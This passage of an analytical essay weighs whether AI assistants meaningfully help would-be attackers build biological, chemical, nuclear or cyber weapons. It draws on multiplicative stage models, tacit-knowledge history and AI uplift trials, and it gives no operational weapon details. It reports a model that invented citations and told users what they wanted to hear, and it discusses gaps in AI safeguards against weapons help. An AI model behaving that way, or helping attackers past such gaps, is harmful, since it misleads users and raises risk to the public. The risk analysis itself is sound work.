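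P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

If a project has six stages, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all six is 1.6%, or one in 64. If an assistant raises the chance of success to 90% at four of the stages and can't help with the other two, the chance of completing all six rises to 16%. That is about ten times as high, although the chance of success at each aided stage less than doubled.

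If one of the two unaided stages has a 1% chance of success instead of 50%, the assistant raises P from 0.03% to about 0.3%. This is still a tenfold increase, but only about three in a thousand restorers would succeed, compared with 164 in the first case. Even if the assistant made success at the four aided stages certain, P would be only 0.5%. People can read the model correctly whether they stress the tenfold increase or the 0.3%.

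Economists have used this multiplication for decades. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his version after the component that failed when the space shuttle Challenger exploded. In his theory a worker's skill, q, is the share of a product's value that one can expect to survive that worker's task. A q of 0.95 might mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Leaving out capital, the expected output of a process with n tasks is

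E(y) = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is the output per worker if everyone performs perfectly.

Skill at one task therefore adds more to the chance of success when the other tasks are likely to go well. In the six-stage example, raising one stage from 50% to 90% adds just over one percentage point to the chance of success if the other five stages are at 50%, but almost 24 points if they are at 90%. By this measure, an assistant helps most when the person is already good at everything it can't help with. That fits Amodei's expectation that trained people would also benefit.

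Kremer also shows that higher-skilled workers will use technologies that involve more tasks. Someone with a 90% chance of success at each stage can complete a six-stage project slightly more than half the time, and raising that chance to 99% allows 68 stages with about the same odds. Better help could therefore lead people to attempt more complicated projects, as well as to succeed more often at those they would have tried anyway.

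Kremer's theory also assumes that quantity can't make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs are no substitute for a good one. This assumption fits AI less well, because an AI assistant can produce fifty designs for a bracket as easily as one. Quantity then makes up for quality, but only if the user can recognise the best design.

The 1% stage also stops people only if they can't get round it. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a paper about why some countries are so much richer than others, makes a similar qualification. Trouble at any point in a production chain can reduce output sharply, provided the inputs are complementary, meaning that more of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. A restorer who can't cover a wing with fabric might buy one that is already covered. An assistant could suggest this kind of substitution, which replaces a very difficult stage with an easy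 one.

### Who gets through the chain

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model a biological attack as a chain of N independent steps, all of which an actor has to pass. They use the model to examine whether attacks are more likely to come from many weak actors or a few powerful ones. The chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off for strong ones. In the model, most actors have very little power and a few have a great deal. Sandberg and Nelson found that if an attack did happen, the perpetrator would probably be a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous.

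The number of steps makes the difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10,000 amateurs have a 20% chance of success at each stage of restoring an aircraft, and ten professional workshops have a 90% chance. With six stages, the amateurs would on average finish fewer than one aircraft between them, and the workshops about five. With three stages, the amateurs would finish 80 and the workshops about seven. Sandberg and Nelson describe the same reversal, in which weak actors quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of necessary steps falls. An assistant that made success at three of the six stages almost certain for everybody would have much the same effect as removing those stages.

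They also found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors most. This gives some support to people who expect physical obstacles to remain however much advice improves. But the model measures an actor's power on a single scale, while an assistant supplies expertise without money, equipment or practical skill. It would help a weak actor a lot at some steps and not at all at others.

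Putting real numbers into such a chain is difficult. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, tried it with five stages and data from an OpenAI experiment. In that experiment, 100 people wrote plans, half using only the internet and half using the internet and a chatbot, and experts scored the accuracy of each stage out of ten. Walsh treated the scores as probabilities, sampled from them 10,000 times and multiplied the results. The average product was 0.5% without the chatbot and 1.7% with it.

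Improving each of five stages by about 28% can produce a threefold difference when the stages are multiplied together. Walsh also reports that OpenAI had found no statistical difference between the groups. A plan marked six out of ten may have no chance of success if it lacks one essential step, so the mark doesn't mean a 60% chance. Walsh acknowledges that making a plan and carrying it out are different abilities, and that a chain can oversimplify. His calculation shows how to use the method, but I would not read its percentages as estimates of anyone's real chances.

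### When stages are linked or allow another try

People who succeed at one stage are usually more likely to succeed at the next, because careful, well-organised people tend to do better at all of them. Suppose half of all restorers are careful and have a 90% chance of success at each of the six stages, while the other half are careless and have a 10% chance. The average at each stage is still 50%, but 27% of restorers finish, compared with 1.6% if success at each stage were independent. Nearly all of those who finish are careful.

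If everyone now gets an assistant that guarantees a 90% chance of success at four of the stages, the careful restorers gain nothing, because they were already at 90%. The careless ones still fail at the two unaided stages, so the overall success rate stays at about 27%. When the stages were independent, raising the same four averages from 50% to 90% multiplied the success rate by ten. An estimate of what an assistant adds can therefore be badly wrong if it uses only the average score at each stage and ignores whether the same people do well throughout. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) extends Kremer's model to workers with two tasks each to study this kind of correlation between skills.

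Correlation also affects arguments made in words. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* considers the chance that a moderately well-resourced programme would develop and use new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. It judges each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. That may well be right, but a programme that has already defied international agreements and spent heavily is more likely than most to continue, so the estimate for each later step has to take the earlier ones into account.

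An assistant can also cause related errors across tasks. If it mistakes the restorer's aircraft for a later model, the error may affect the parts list, the weight calculation and the schedule. The assistant may repeat the mistake when asked to check its work.

Retrying failed stages raises a project's chance of success, whereas adding stages lowers it. Three independent tries at each stage raise the chance of passing a 50% stage to 88%, and the chance of passing six such stages from 1.6% to 45%. Retries help much less with a very hard stage. One with a 1% chance of success would need 69 tries to reach an even chance. Tries are also seldom independent, because a person who doesn't know what went wrong will probably repeat the mistake. Diagnosing the failure lets them change the next try. Aum Shinrikyo had money for many attempts but learned little from its failures.

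Some stages of a project cannot be retried. The restorer can practise riveting on scrap metal, but a failed first flight may end the project. Kremer considers processes in which workers can catch a mistake before anyone wastes more effort on the faulty item. In his example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. The best workers belong at the end of such a process, because a late mistake destroys more work. Someone working alone cannot hand the last stage to a more skilled person.

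### Why the user has to be proficient

Someone has to define the tasks that an AI assistant completes. A proficient user with a faulty engine would describe when it cuts out, what they have ruled out and which instruments they have, then ask for the most likely causes and a test to tell them apart. Writing that request takes some understanding of engines, or at least a good idea of what a mechanic would want to know.

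The user also has to notice wrong answers. Suppose each answer has a 95% chance of being right, a project depends on 20 answers, and any uncorrected error ruins it. A user who trusts every answer succeeds 36% of the time, while one who notices four out of five errors and gets them corrected succeeds 82% of the time. With 100 answers the figures are 0.6% and 37%, so the relative advantage of noticing errors grows with the length of the project. Many errors in real projects do no damage, which makes success more likely than these figures suggest, but some errors can't be detected until the aircraft flies.

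Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026, found weaknesses that make the user's judgement important. Specialists in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned the model over two days and found it very useful for summarising literature and producing many ideas quickly. But it was overconfident, invented citations, tended to tell users what they wanted to hear and was poor at separating valuable ideas from implausible ones. Stronger models have appeared since, so the details may be out of date.

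A beginner is badly placed to make up for these weaknesses because the person who most needs an answer is often the least able to check it. Managing other projects teaches people to ask for reasons, run inexpensive tests and distrust results that look too good, but it doesn't teach them to recognize a plausible but wrong figure for a propeller.

The level of skill a user needs is probably falling. An assistant can ask for missing details, propose its own list of tasks and compare several answers before giving one. Models that can finish a week's work also need fewer and broader instructions than models that can finish only an hour's. The user still has to judge the result, although some failures are obvious, such as an engine that doesn't start.

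### One long conversation or a single plan

The same skills affect how long a person needs an assistant. Anthropic assumes that creating a biological weapon takes on the order of months, and that a non-expert would probably need dozens of exchanges with a model over weeks or months. It uses these assumptions to decide which weaknesses in its safeguards are most urgent. If they are right, a brief lapse in the safeguards is much less serious than a lasting one.

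The restoration suggests why the assumption is plausible. An assistant could find the manuals, compare the engines and draw up a schedule in one sitting, but it couldn't diagnose a fault that hadn't happened yet. A plan that covered every possibility would soon become unmanageable, because a project with ten points that could each turn out three ways has 59,049 possible paths.

Most of those paths are very unlikely, however. A good repair manual is useful because the same few faults keep recurring, and a detailed plan that covered the common failures might likewise be enough for a simple project or a resourceful person. An expert might need even less, perhaps the answer to one question that had held up the work.

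Anthropic says it can't say confidently whether a non-expert could get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. It still expects people with months to spend to benefit far more from continuing help than from a single session. If that is wrong, the company thinks its safeguards would still reduce the risk, but it is less confident about how much.

The assumption still influences Anthropic's judgements. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's August report raised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", because the earlier report had overlooked a gap in the safeguards. The company was still somewhat reassured that most of the affected conversations were short. That is reasonable if a non-expert needs sustained help, but much less so if one good session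 is enough.

Anthropic finds it hard to infer from short tests how much a model would help someone through a complex project lasting months. The company doesn't know how skilled such a person would be, and it has to test models on substitutes for the dangerous tasks. Experts also disagree about how much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, which conversation may not be able to supply.

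## Whether information is what a would-be attacker lacks

Premise 4 is that a lack of information and expertise is one of the main things stopping people who want to cause mass harm. Premise 5 is that the remaining barriers would not stop enough of them. Some critics of premise 4 think everything an attacker needs to know is already public, so an AI servant adds little. Others think the main obstacle has always been practical skill that documents can't convey. Both objections depend on what "access to information" means, and people use the phrase for four different things.

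### Public, findable, understood, applied

Suppose the maker of the restorer's aircraft learned in 1961 that one batch of propeller hubs tended to crack, and printed a warning in a trade newsletter. A library still holds the newsletter, so the fact is public. The restorer will find the warning only if they know the newsletter exists or already suspect the hub. To understand it, they have to work out that the obsolete part number in the warning refers to the hub in their barn. To apply it, they have to inspect that hub, tell a crack from a scratch and decide whether the aircraft is safe to fly.

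An AI assistant can't make a public fact more public, but it can improve the other three kinds of access. It can search thousands of newsletters, decode the part number and write a list of checks for this particular hub. It probably improves the last kind least, since someone still has to look at the metal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the people who need the warning find it, 20% of those understand it and 30% of those apply it correctly. Then only 0.6% benefit from a fact that has been public for decades. If an assistant raises the three shares to 95%, 80% and 40%, about 30% benefit, roughly fifty times as many. An assistant can therefore make an enormous difference even if all the information is already on the internet.

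The physicist Michael Nielsen considers the same objection, "can't you just Google this?", in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He thinks it was reasonable for early AI systems but gets weaker as models get better at combining many sources into something people can act on. He adds that even a system that only combines what is in the scientific literature would be doing much of what an outstanding scientist does.

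The distinction also affects how courts might apply California's SB 53, which makes an exception for information already public in substantially similar form. Forty scattered documents and one worked answer may contain the same facts, but whether their form is substantially similar is debatable. A regulator who checked only whether the facts were public would miss most of what an assistant contributes.

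### Three physicists and a library

In spring 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, began testing how far a few capable people could get with public information. It asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon without using any secrets. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment because people worried at the time that an unknown number of other countries would get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, has collected the surviving records.

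The participants could use unclassified literature and the laboratory's computers, but not classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that they could not infer from a surprised expression that they were on the right track. The organisers left out engineering and fabrication to study design alone. They expected the work to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their final draft in December 1966, after three man-years of effort by the laboratory's count.

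The experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could design a credible weapon. Dobson recalled that James Frank, a veteran designer at the laboratory, told them the device would have worked. *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that the study caused a stir when it became widely known in 2003, because it was an official report from the 1960s stating that essentially no secrets were left in weapon design.

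There are two reservations about this. First, the Nuclear Museum quotes a critique by two Livermore physicists, Eby and Germain, who found that the laboratory's detailed calculations disagreed with the participants'. Censors removed so much of the critique that outsiders can't tell how serious the disagreement was. Second, Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, and put these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

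The experiment is good evidence for premises 2 and 3. Three proficient people spent years almost entirely on information tasks and produced a complete design. An AI servant would presumably have saved them much of that time. But the experiment is poor evidence for premise 4, because able people could get the information long before AI, and no individual or small group is known to have built such a weapon since. Nielsen mentions at least two people who later worked out plausible designs. He thinks the designs may have stayed on paper because nuclear material is so hard to get, which the National Security Archive considers the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. The experiment's cost estimate for producing the material was based on several hundred staff and tens of millions of dollars in 1960s money.

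### When true information is dangerous

A fact can add to the danger even if it was already public. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes several types, including data hazards, where specific details such as a blueprint create the danger, and idea hazards, where the general idea is enough because a suitably prepared person can work out the rest. The Nth Country participants had the general idea, and they listed knowing that a bomb could be built as one of their advantages over the scientists of the 1940s, who had not been sure.

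An attention hazard arises when someone merely points to an especially potent idea. Bostrom reasons that because there are countless ways to do harm, an adversary faces a vast search and gains a lot from a hint about where to look. Suppose an archive holds 10,000 expired patents, one of which would make its reader rich. Even though every patent is public, a tip about which one to read would be worth a fortune. Before AI, somebody usually had to publish the hint to create an attention hazard. An AI assistant could compare the options for a single user in private, so the hint no longer has to come from a careless expert.

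Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because secrecy makes the idea look valuable. He doesn't estimate how common or serious information hazards are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. His classification therefore shows that premise 4 can hold for public facts, but not how often it does.

Nielsen's "recipe for ruin" is the extreme case of premise 4. He defines such recipes in *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests* (2023) as "simple, easily implementable but catastrophic technologies". An individual with the right knowledge could make one, and it would threaten civilisation. Nobody knows of any. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could destroy the world by following easy instructions. The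 question is about physics and existing human abilities, so one can ask it without assuming anything about AI. Nielsen found that people's intuitions differ greatly, and that many imaginative scientists with a broad knowledge of technology think such recipes plausible.

Nielsen lists four possibilities, any one of which would be enough to prevent recipes for ruin from being used: the recipes don't exist, very advanced AI can't develop them, safeguards keep people from learning them, or nobody who learns them is both willing and able to use them. He has strong doubts about all four.

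By definition, a would-be attacker lacks only the knowledge needed to carry out a recipe for ruin, so premises 4 and 5 are automatically true of it. The definition doesn't establish whether real methods of attack are like that. Nielsen's account of what limits scientific discovery is more useful here. He describes intellectual, resource and experimental barriers. Intelligence directly lowers the first and can lower the second, as when cleverer detectors make an experiment cheaper. How much it lowers the third depends on the subject. A very capable AI could get a long way by reasoning from accurate theories where they exist, but observation or experiment is still needed where results depend on accidents of history, as they do in the human body.

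Nielsen also explains why public debate on this subject is so unsatisfying. The most persuasive argument that a catastrophe is possible would describe in detail how to cause one, and publishing it would make the catastrophe more likely. Responsible people therefore keep their arguments vague, and sceptics reasonably object to the vagueness.

### What the documents leave out

The classic case against premise 4, like the Nth Country Experiment, concerns nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that making them depends crucially on knowledge embodied in people rather than in words or equations. If the designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat something like the original invention. Physics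 Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the two sociologists' definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can store, copy and transfer by impersonal means. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have not put into that form and perhaps cannot.

The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* uses the everyday example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but hardly anyone can explain. The historical examples concern the atomic bomb. Physicists expected the design work at Los Alamos to be easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. In 1945 a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy it, with Stalin's full support, and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several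 British scientists had worked on it.

These delays reflect more than a lack of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to create a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing the material took a massive effort. A cleaner test would be a country given both the design and the material, and Pakistan may have been one. According to press accounts cited in Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough nuclear material for two bombs in 1982, but this barely accelerated Pakistan's programme because its scientists still had to learn how to build a bomb.

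Dennis, writing in a CIA journal in 2013, also describes Livermore's early years. When the laboratory opened in 1952, it had all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos, yet its first two tests were embarrassing failures. Its designers had chosen unfamiliar designs and materials, which must explain part of this. The failures are compatible with the laboratory's later report that three newcomers had succeeded without any secrets, because the newcomers only had to produce a design. Frank made much the same point when he presented the experiment to officials. He thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer.

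Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but that it makes early failures more likely, raises the cost and delays success. He values the delay because it gives governments time to respond. The same delay could stop an individual, since someone working alone on limited savings may give up after two failed years where a state would carry on. However, MacKenzie and Spinardi's findings don't rule out that people prepared to take short cuts could put together a crude device fairly quickly.

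### Biological weapons and the knowledge of teams

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, has made the most detailed version of this argument about biological weapons. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* draws on interviews with scientists from the former American and Soviet programmes. In a 2012 article with the same main title, she argues that having the necessary information and expertise doesn't guarantee success. Results also depended on how programmes organised and managed the work, and secrecy hurt them by limiting what colleagues learned from each other. She found the same constraints in small programmes, including Aum Shinrikyo's.

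*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a case that closely resembles a controlled comparison. A Soviet institute designed a weapon that a plant in Kazakhstan had to produce. The plant received extensive written instructions and samples, but its staff couldn't make the weapon until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the local equipment, skills and conditions took another three years. The whole effort took five years, and the product still differed from the original.

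She explains this by distinguishing tacit knowledge according to who holds it. Individuals have personal knowledge, some of it unconscious, which others can learn only by working alongside them for a long time. Teams have communal knowledge that no single member possesses. If the four players in a string quartet join different orchestras, for example, they keep their individual technique but lose the way they played together. Organisations have work habits that help or hinder learning. On this view, no individual can hold all the knowledge a programme needs, which would greatly reduce the threat from lone attackers.

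The evidence is strong for the programmes she studied, but it's less clear how far it applies to individuals. A lone attacker's task is easier in one way, because they may need only one crude success, whereas a Soviet plant had to produce a military weapon reliably and in bulk. But a lone attacker also lacks the plant's trained staff, money, samples and government backing, and even with these the plant failed until the experts arrived. Few historical cases would show which effect is larger.

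### The claim that the barrier is overstated

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (RAND, 2025) that AI developers underestimate the danger because their assessments wrongly assume that making such weapons requires tacit knowledge, meaning hands-on skills that are hard to put into words. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, explains that tacit knowledge stops being tacit once someone puts it into words. What looked like one skill may then turn out to be several, such as choosing between alternatives or recognising a common fault, and an AI could give advice on each of them.

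Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Behring Breivik, who had no scientific training and learned to build a bomb from material he found online. His notes show that, besides following instructions, he had to deal with practical constraints, choose among methods and find out why things went wrong. Brent and McKelvey judge this work to be more complex than the laboratory biology they are writing about. They argue that since an untrained man could do it without a teacher, people should no longer take comfort in the idea that such work requires an apprenticeship.

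The example shows that persistence and troubleshooting can sometimes replace training. But it was chosen because Breivik succeeded, so it doesn't show how many people tried something similar and failed. The comparison with biology is also disputable, since a chemical process doesn't require keeping organisms alive. And if his case is evidence that the practical barrier is low, it is also evidence that a determined person could get the necessary information without an AI assistant in 2011, which weakens premise 4 for attacks of that kind.

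Brent and McKelvey also questioned three AI models from 2024 and judged the models' guidance accurate. They infer that models could already guide motivated users. Accurate guidance shows that a model understands a task, which is the third kind of access. A conversation can't show whether a reader could act on that guidance, which is the fourth kind.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that arguments like this define tacit knowledge too narrowly. She accepts that experts can write down one kind, laboratory tips, but distinguishes it from personal skill and a team's shared knowledge. A user without a grounding in the field can't tell which of an AI's instructions are wrong, and even perfect instructions are still explicit knowledge, which doesn't give the user manual skill or adjust to local conditions. Experts would find the advice easier to use, but they would still have to check it in the laboratory.

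OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows the narrow definition in practice. The company tested models on tacit knowledge with multiple-choice questions meant to have answers that people outside the field wouldn't know, for instance because finding them would require tracking down a paper's authors. All the models scored above 63%, the 80th percentile among experts with doctorates, but below the experts' consensus score of 80%. Models have improved since August 2025, so the scores matter less than the method. The answer to a multiple-choice question is already in words, so although it is hard to find, it isn't tacit in MacKenzie and Spinardi's stronger sense.

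Part of this dispute is about what "tacit knowledge" means. If it means knowledge that nobody can express, then by definition AI can't supply it in conversation. But AI may supply a good deal of it if the term means knowledge that nobody has expressed yet. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) supports this second possibility in a harmless field. In its method, a language model studies experts' decisions, finds the patterns behind them and writes these out as steps for novices. However, the method needs a record of what the experts did, and it extracts judgement rather than manual skill.

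Whether a skill can be put into words may also matter less than how people learn it. Few people can explain how to ride a bicycle, yet most children learn within weeks, because each attempt is quick and they know at once when they have made a mistake. Casting a large bell is much harder to learn alone, even with an excellent book, because each attempt takes weeks and a crack may have a dozen causes. The practical barrier should therefore be strongest where attempts are slow, expensive or dangerous and failures are hard to interpret. An assistant can help interpret failures, which is the diagnostic work that Amodei worries about, but it can't pay for the attempts or make them safer to carry out in secret.

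Some critics object to the kind of evidence more than to the definition. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) accept that worries about AI and biology may be valid, but object that hypothetical scenarios are drawing attention away from weapons that states already have and use. They want a threat assessment that goes beyond proof of concept before policy changes. In a review first posted in December 2024, Sara Hooker and co-authors similarly found the research immature and often speculative, and concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk.

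This is a fair demand, but Nielsen's paradox limits how far anyone can meet it in public, because the most convincing demonstration would itself be dangerous. Researchers can partly meet it with harmless substitutes, such as trials in which novices do ordinary laboratory work with and without AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, describes the results on laboratory tasks as mixed and still counts practical skill among the significant barriers. It also suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices, since they ask better questions and can judge the answers. The findings are less reassuring for computer-based tasks, where *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) concludes that models may be materially lowering the barrier of expertise. Those tasks have no hands-on stage, so this result is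 evidence about understanding more than about practical skill.

### A scenario that two biologists doubted

In 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt wrote four concrete scenarios in which a future AI leads to catastrophe and asked experts whether they would work. In one, a terrorist group steals a highly capable scientific model, recruits a few people with doctorates in biology and spends two years developing a weapon. Steinhardt assumed an AI with human-level planning and several superhuman skills, but he acknowledged that the group might still fail because real laboratories rely on equipment and tacit knowledge that take many years to build up.

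Two biologists thought the scenario might be possible but leaned towards judging it infeasible. They doubted that even a very strong conceptual understanding could make up for tests the group could not run, which is Nielsen's experimental barrier. Steinhardt ranked the scenario as the least plausible of his four and said that looking into the details had moderately lowered his estimate of the risk.

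However, the biologists thought other routes to the same general kind of disaster were more feasible, though they were very uncertain. Any detailed scenario is less likely than the class of events it belongs to, so refuting one lowers the estimated total risk only by that scenario's share. Two experts are also a very small sample, but the exercise revealed a specific obstacle that the general argument had left out. Other people who write about this risk could test their scenarios in the same way without publishing the details.

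### Whether machines can replace practised hands

Much of this debate assumes that a person has to do the physical work, but automation could change that. In a remote or "cloud" laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and machines carry them out, so the customer needs information instead of manual skill. In the restorer's case, the project took 670 hours with an AI, 600 of them hands-on. If an automated workshop could do 400 of those hands-on hours, the restorer would have 270 hours of work left.

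Skills have moved from people into equipment before. According to Dennis, researchers in the 1930s who wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often couldn't build one from the published papers and had to bring in someone trained in the inventor's laboratory. Today a company can buy an accelerator and train its staff to use it. Tacit knowledge therefore changes over time, and a barrier that held in the Soviet cases might not last.

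Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this pattern helps attackers less than it seems to. In an interview summarised by George Mason University (2024), she argues that new tools, including AI, create new problems that take new expertise to solve. The cyclotron example supports both her view and Dennis's, since buyers stopped needing the skill only after decades of standardisation in a legitimate market. Standard machines work best for standard jobs, so a project that needs something unusual still depends on people who know how to adapt them.

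An AI assistant might supply some of that expertise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that AI agents have outperformed the median human expert on laboratory-automation tasks. This suggests that knowing how to direct the machines is becoming less of an obstacle. It doesn't show that an unqualified stranger could get access to a suitable laboratory, or that the machines could complete a long project without skilled staff. Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, lists automated cloud laboratories as a possible future concern, and little published evidence shows that they have already removed the practical barrier.

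A remote laboratory also brings other people back into the project, after the AI assistant reduced the number a plotter had to consult. The laboratory's operator is a company with a business to protect. It receives the instructions, handles the materials, and can ask who the customer is and what the work is for. How much protection this gives depends on whether operators ask, and on controls over materials.

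### Four kinds of attack compared

For nuclear weapons, the main obstacle is getting fissile material. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that a few gifted people could produce a design in the 1960s, and the history of Pakistan's programme suggests that construction takes further skill. But lack of material would stop an individual before that skill mattered, because producing it takes an industry and states guard what exists. Decades later, Selden believed that a terrorist group could succeed with great technical ability and a lot of resources, which excludes almost everyone this argument is about. Premise 5 is therefore false for an individual whose only help is a servant that handles information.

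Information matters for chemical weapons, but probably less than materials or practical skill. Chemicals behave more predictably than living things, which makes written guidance more useful. But they don't reproduce, so greater harm generally requires more material, and therefore more purchases, space and dangerous handling. Aum Shinrikyo fits this pattern, since its chemical attack on the subway killed people and its biological attacks apparently harmed nobody. But even with its money and staff, the cult fell far short of the mass death its leader wanted, and an assistant's advice would be much less useful to a person who had neither.

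Premise 4 matters most for biological weapons, where the evidence is also most contested. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers knowledge, more than materials, the main obstacle, but she denies that an AI can provide the right kind. Living organisms are sensitive to their surroundings and behave unpredictably, so experience helps more than instructions. But some of them can spread, so the amount of material limits the harm less than it does with chemicals. If Brent and McKelvey are right about tacit knowledge, better AI removes much of the protection that the need for experience provides, whereas most of it remains for now if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, which was a sensible decision given this uncertainty.

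Cyberattacks come closest to satisfying premise 4. The product is itself information, so making it takes almost no manual skill that an AI would lack, and a failed attempt usually costs far less than a failed physical experiment. One of the scenarios Steinhardt considered most plausible involved a cyberattack, and Bengio and colleagues found growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real operations. The argument is weaker at a later step, because most cyberattacks steal money or data or interrupt services. To cause mass harm in the sense used here, an attack would have to disable something many lives depend on, for long enough that people couldn't restore it or manage without it. Defenders can also use AI, and unlike a lone attacker, they can legitimately test their own systems and repair the flaws they find.

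## Experiments on how much an AI assistant adds

Researchers can directly test part of the dispute about practical knowledge by giving some people an AI assistant and others only the internet, then comparing their results on the same tasks. The difference in results is called the uplift. An uplift figure means little unless the reader knows who took part, what they had to do and what the comparison group could use.

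The uplift an AI model gives depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an amateur has a 2% chance of making a good telescope with no help, 10% with the internet, 20% with last year's best public AI model and 24% with this year's. The new model's uplift is then twelvefold over no help, 2.4-fold over the internet and 1.2-fold over the old model. Someone who wants to know how much AI has changed amateur astronomy needs the comparison with the internet. A company deciding whether to release the new model may care more about the comparison with the old one, because people can already use the old one.

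Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large change. If ten successive models each multiply the chance of success by 1.2, that chance rises about sixfold, although no single release looks important. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assesses both how much risk its models add beyond the risk from other companies' models and how much risk there would be if every company had similar models and practices.

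### When a 2.5-fold gain matters

The table applies the same 2.5-fold gain to four invented starting rates.

| Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Extra successes per 1,000 people | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.25% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4% | 10% | 60 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 50% | 300 | 4 |
| 36% | 90% | 540 | 16 |

For a hobby, the top row's gain is trivial and the bottom row's is enormous. For mass harm, even the top row's gain might matter, depending on how many people attempt it.

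The last column is there because several studies report their results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25 and a 50% chance means odds of 1. Going from 20% to 50% quadruples the odds but multiplies the chance by only 2.5. The two measures nearly agree when success is rare but differ greatly when it is common, and people often mistake one for the other.

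Many trials also score written plans instead of testing whether they work, so a 2.5-fold increase in score does not necessarily mean a 2.5-fold increase in the chance of success.

### Trials of written plans

In an influential experiment that the research institute RAND published in January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams of three plan a hypothetical biological attack over seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. The comparison included about a dozen teams, so it could have detected only a large effect. The chatbots had their normal safeguards and refused some requests, so the result reflects the safeguards as well as the information the models contained.

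OpenAI's trial from the same month, which supplied the scores for Walsh's five-stage calculation, had 100 participants, half of them experts with doctorates in biology and half students. The experts were given a version of GPT-4 that answered such questions directly. With AI, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of ten among the experts and by 0.25 among the students, but neither change was statistically significant.

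Models from 2025 had larger effects. Anthropic gave participants two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet, while the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group scored 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11% (a 1.7-fold uplift), and people with the more capable Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13% (a 2.5-fold uplift).

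Participants who used Opus 4 scored two and a half times as high as the control group, but all of their plans still had critical failures and would not have worked as written. This is only partly reassuring, because a plan with fewer gaps is easier to repair. A real user would also have months to ask the assistant about the remaining gaps, and the trial ended before participants could do this.

Anthropic had treated a 2.8-fold uplift, or a score of 70% against the control group's 25%, as a sign that a model needed its stronger safeguards. If the ± figures mark a plausible range, the uplift from Opus 4 was between 2.0-fold and 3.0-fold, so it is unclear from the trial whether it reached 2.8-fold. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for them, which was the right response to such an uncertain measurement.

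A threshold expressed as a ratio also depends on how well the control group does. If the control group had scored more than about 36%, no model could have reached the 2.8-fold threshold, because nobody can score above 100%. Better search engines or a more knowledgeable control group would therefore make the threshold harder to reach, even if people with the AI produced excellent plans.

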